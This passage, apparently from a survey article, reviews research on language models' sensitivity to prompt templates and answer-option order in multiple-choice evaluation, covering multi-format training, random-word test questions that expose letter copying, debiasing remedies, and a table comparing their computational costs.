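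GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were much less sensitive to format than the small models. On ten of the tasks, their average spreads with two examples were 3.2 and 4.5 points, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A majority vote over templates reduced these spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. A vote is less affected than an average by one very bad template. Some spread remained, presumably because each vote used a different set of templates.

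Training on many templates also leaves a large gap between the best and worst templates. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Their templates differed in wording as well as structure. The gap remained at 40% to 57% of performance with every training method.

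They also tried four worked examples without any training. For three of the four models, this scored lower than ordinary training with one template per dataset. For Qwen3-8B, the examples scored higher on average (0.660 against 0.634, on a measure of word overlap), but the best training on several templates reached 0.673.

Two more elaborate methods explicitly rewarded consistency between templates during training. They mostly did no better than training on one template at a time, because the consistency they produced didn't carry over to new tasks.

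### Training on several question formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the format. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions, with three paraphrases of each version. They counted a version as solved if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right.

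Before training, GLM4-9B solved 12.1% of the test questions in all four formats, and after training on all four, it solved 19.6% in all four. Training on the same questions only in multiple-choice form, with more repetition, raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2% but left the share solved in all four formats at 12.1%. The variety of formats therefore mattered more than additional training. Converting 30% of the training questions to other formats was enough to raise that share to 17.8%.

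Liu and colleagues define robustness as the share of questions solved in all four formats divided by the share solved in at least one. It rose from 0.158 to 0.213. Lucky guesses on the true-or-false statements increase the denominator, so these values probably understate consistency. Among the questions the model solved as a sentence with a blank, the share it also solved in the other three formats rose from 49% to 60%.

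Even after training, four in five questions failed in at least one format. The larger GLM4-32B scored 0.289 for robustness before training, higher than the trained 9B model. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, training on all four formats raised accuracy by about one point or less. The study didn't measure how often reordering changed the answer.

### Removing the labels

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, used meaningless questions to show how models exploit the format. Each of their 1,000 questions and its four options consisted of random words, and the correct option was chosen at random. Accuracy should therefore be about 25%. With five worked examples and lettered options, some models had a median accuracy above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

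The examples revealed the answers because Nowak and colleagues repeatedly moved the correct option to the same position in both the examples and the test questions. A model could therefore score well by copying the letter. OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS even referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Training a model to reason doesn't prevent it from using this pattern, although when a question is meaningless, the model has nothing else to use.

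One remedy replaces each option's letter with a dash and asks the model to write out the full text of its answer. A small embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers, then finds the option closest in meaning to that answer. On the meaningless questions, this lowered the models' median accuracy by 12.5 to 52 points, bringing several close to chance. Others still reached about 50%, since the position of an option remains visible without its letter.

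Across 13 models and five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between orderings fell to about a third of its original value, and average accuracy dropped slightly. Some of this gain comes from how severe the test was, since most of the benchmarks also had all their examples' answers in one position. The improvement might be smaller with ordinary examples, whose answers are mixed. Lower variance also doesn't necessarily mean fewer flips. When Hanna and Feng had models write out their choice with the letters still visible, answers flipped almost as often as before.

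### Costs and remaining effects

The methods differ greatly in how many times they run the model. K is the number of options.

| Method | Model calls per question | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 1, with a longer prompt | Most flips under reordering |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1, with a longer reply | Arguments that depend on the order, and random changes |
| PriDe | K for the sample, 1 for the rest | The flip rate |
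| Batch calibration | 1, plus a batch of other questions | Nearly all flips under reordering |
| Reversal product | 2 | Preferences shared by mirrored letters |
| Vote over rotations | K | Stable wrong answers, and other sets of orderings |
| Vote over all orderings | K × (K − 1) × … × 1 | Stable wrong answers |
| Vote over templates | 1 per template | Effects of option order |
| Pruning and "I don't know" | 1, after a one-off calculation | Some letter imbalance |
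| Multi-format training | 1, after training | Failures in at least one format on most questions |
| Dashes and full-text answers | 1, with about 3% more computing time | Effects of position |

With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe averages 1.15 calls per question, compared with 4 for a vote over rotations and 24 for a vote over all orderings. It takes far more computation if a company doesn't provide letter probabilities. Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers.
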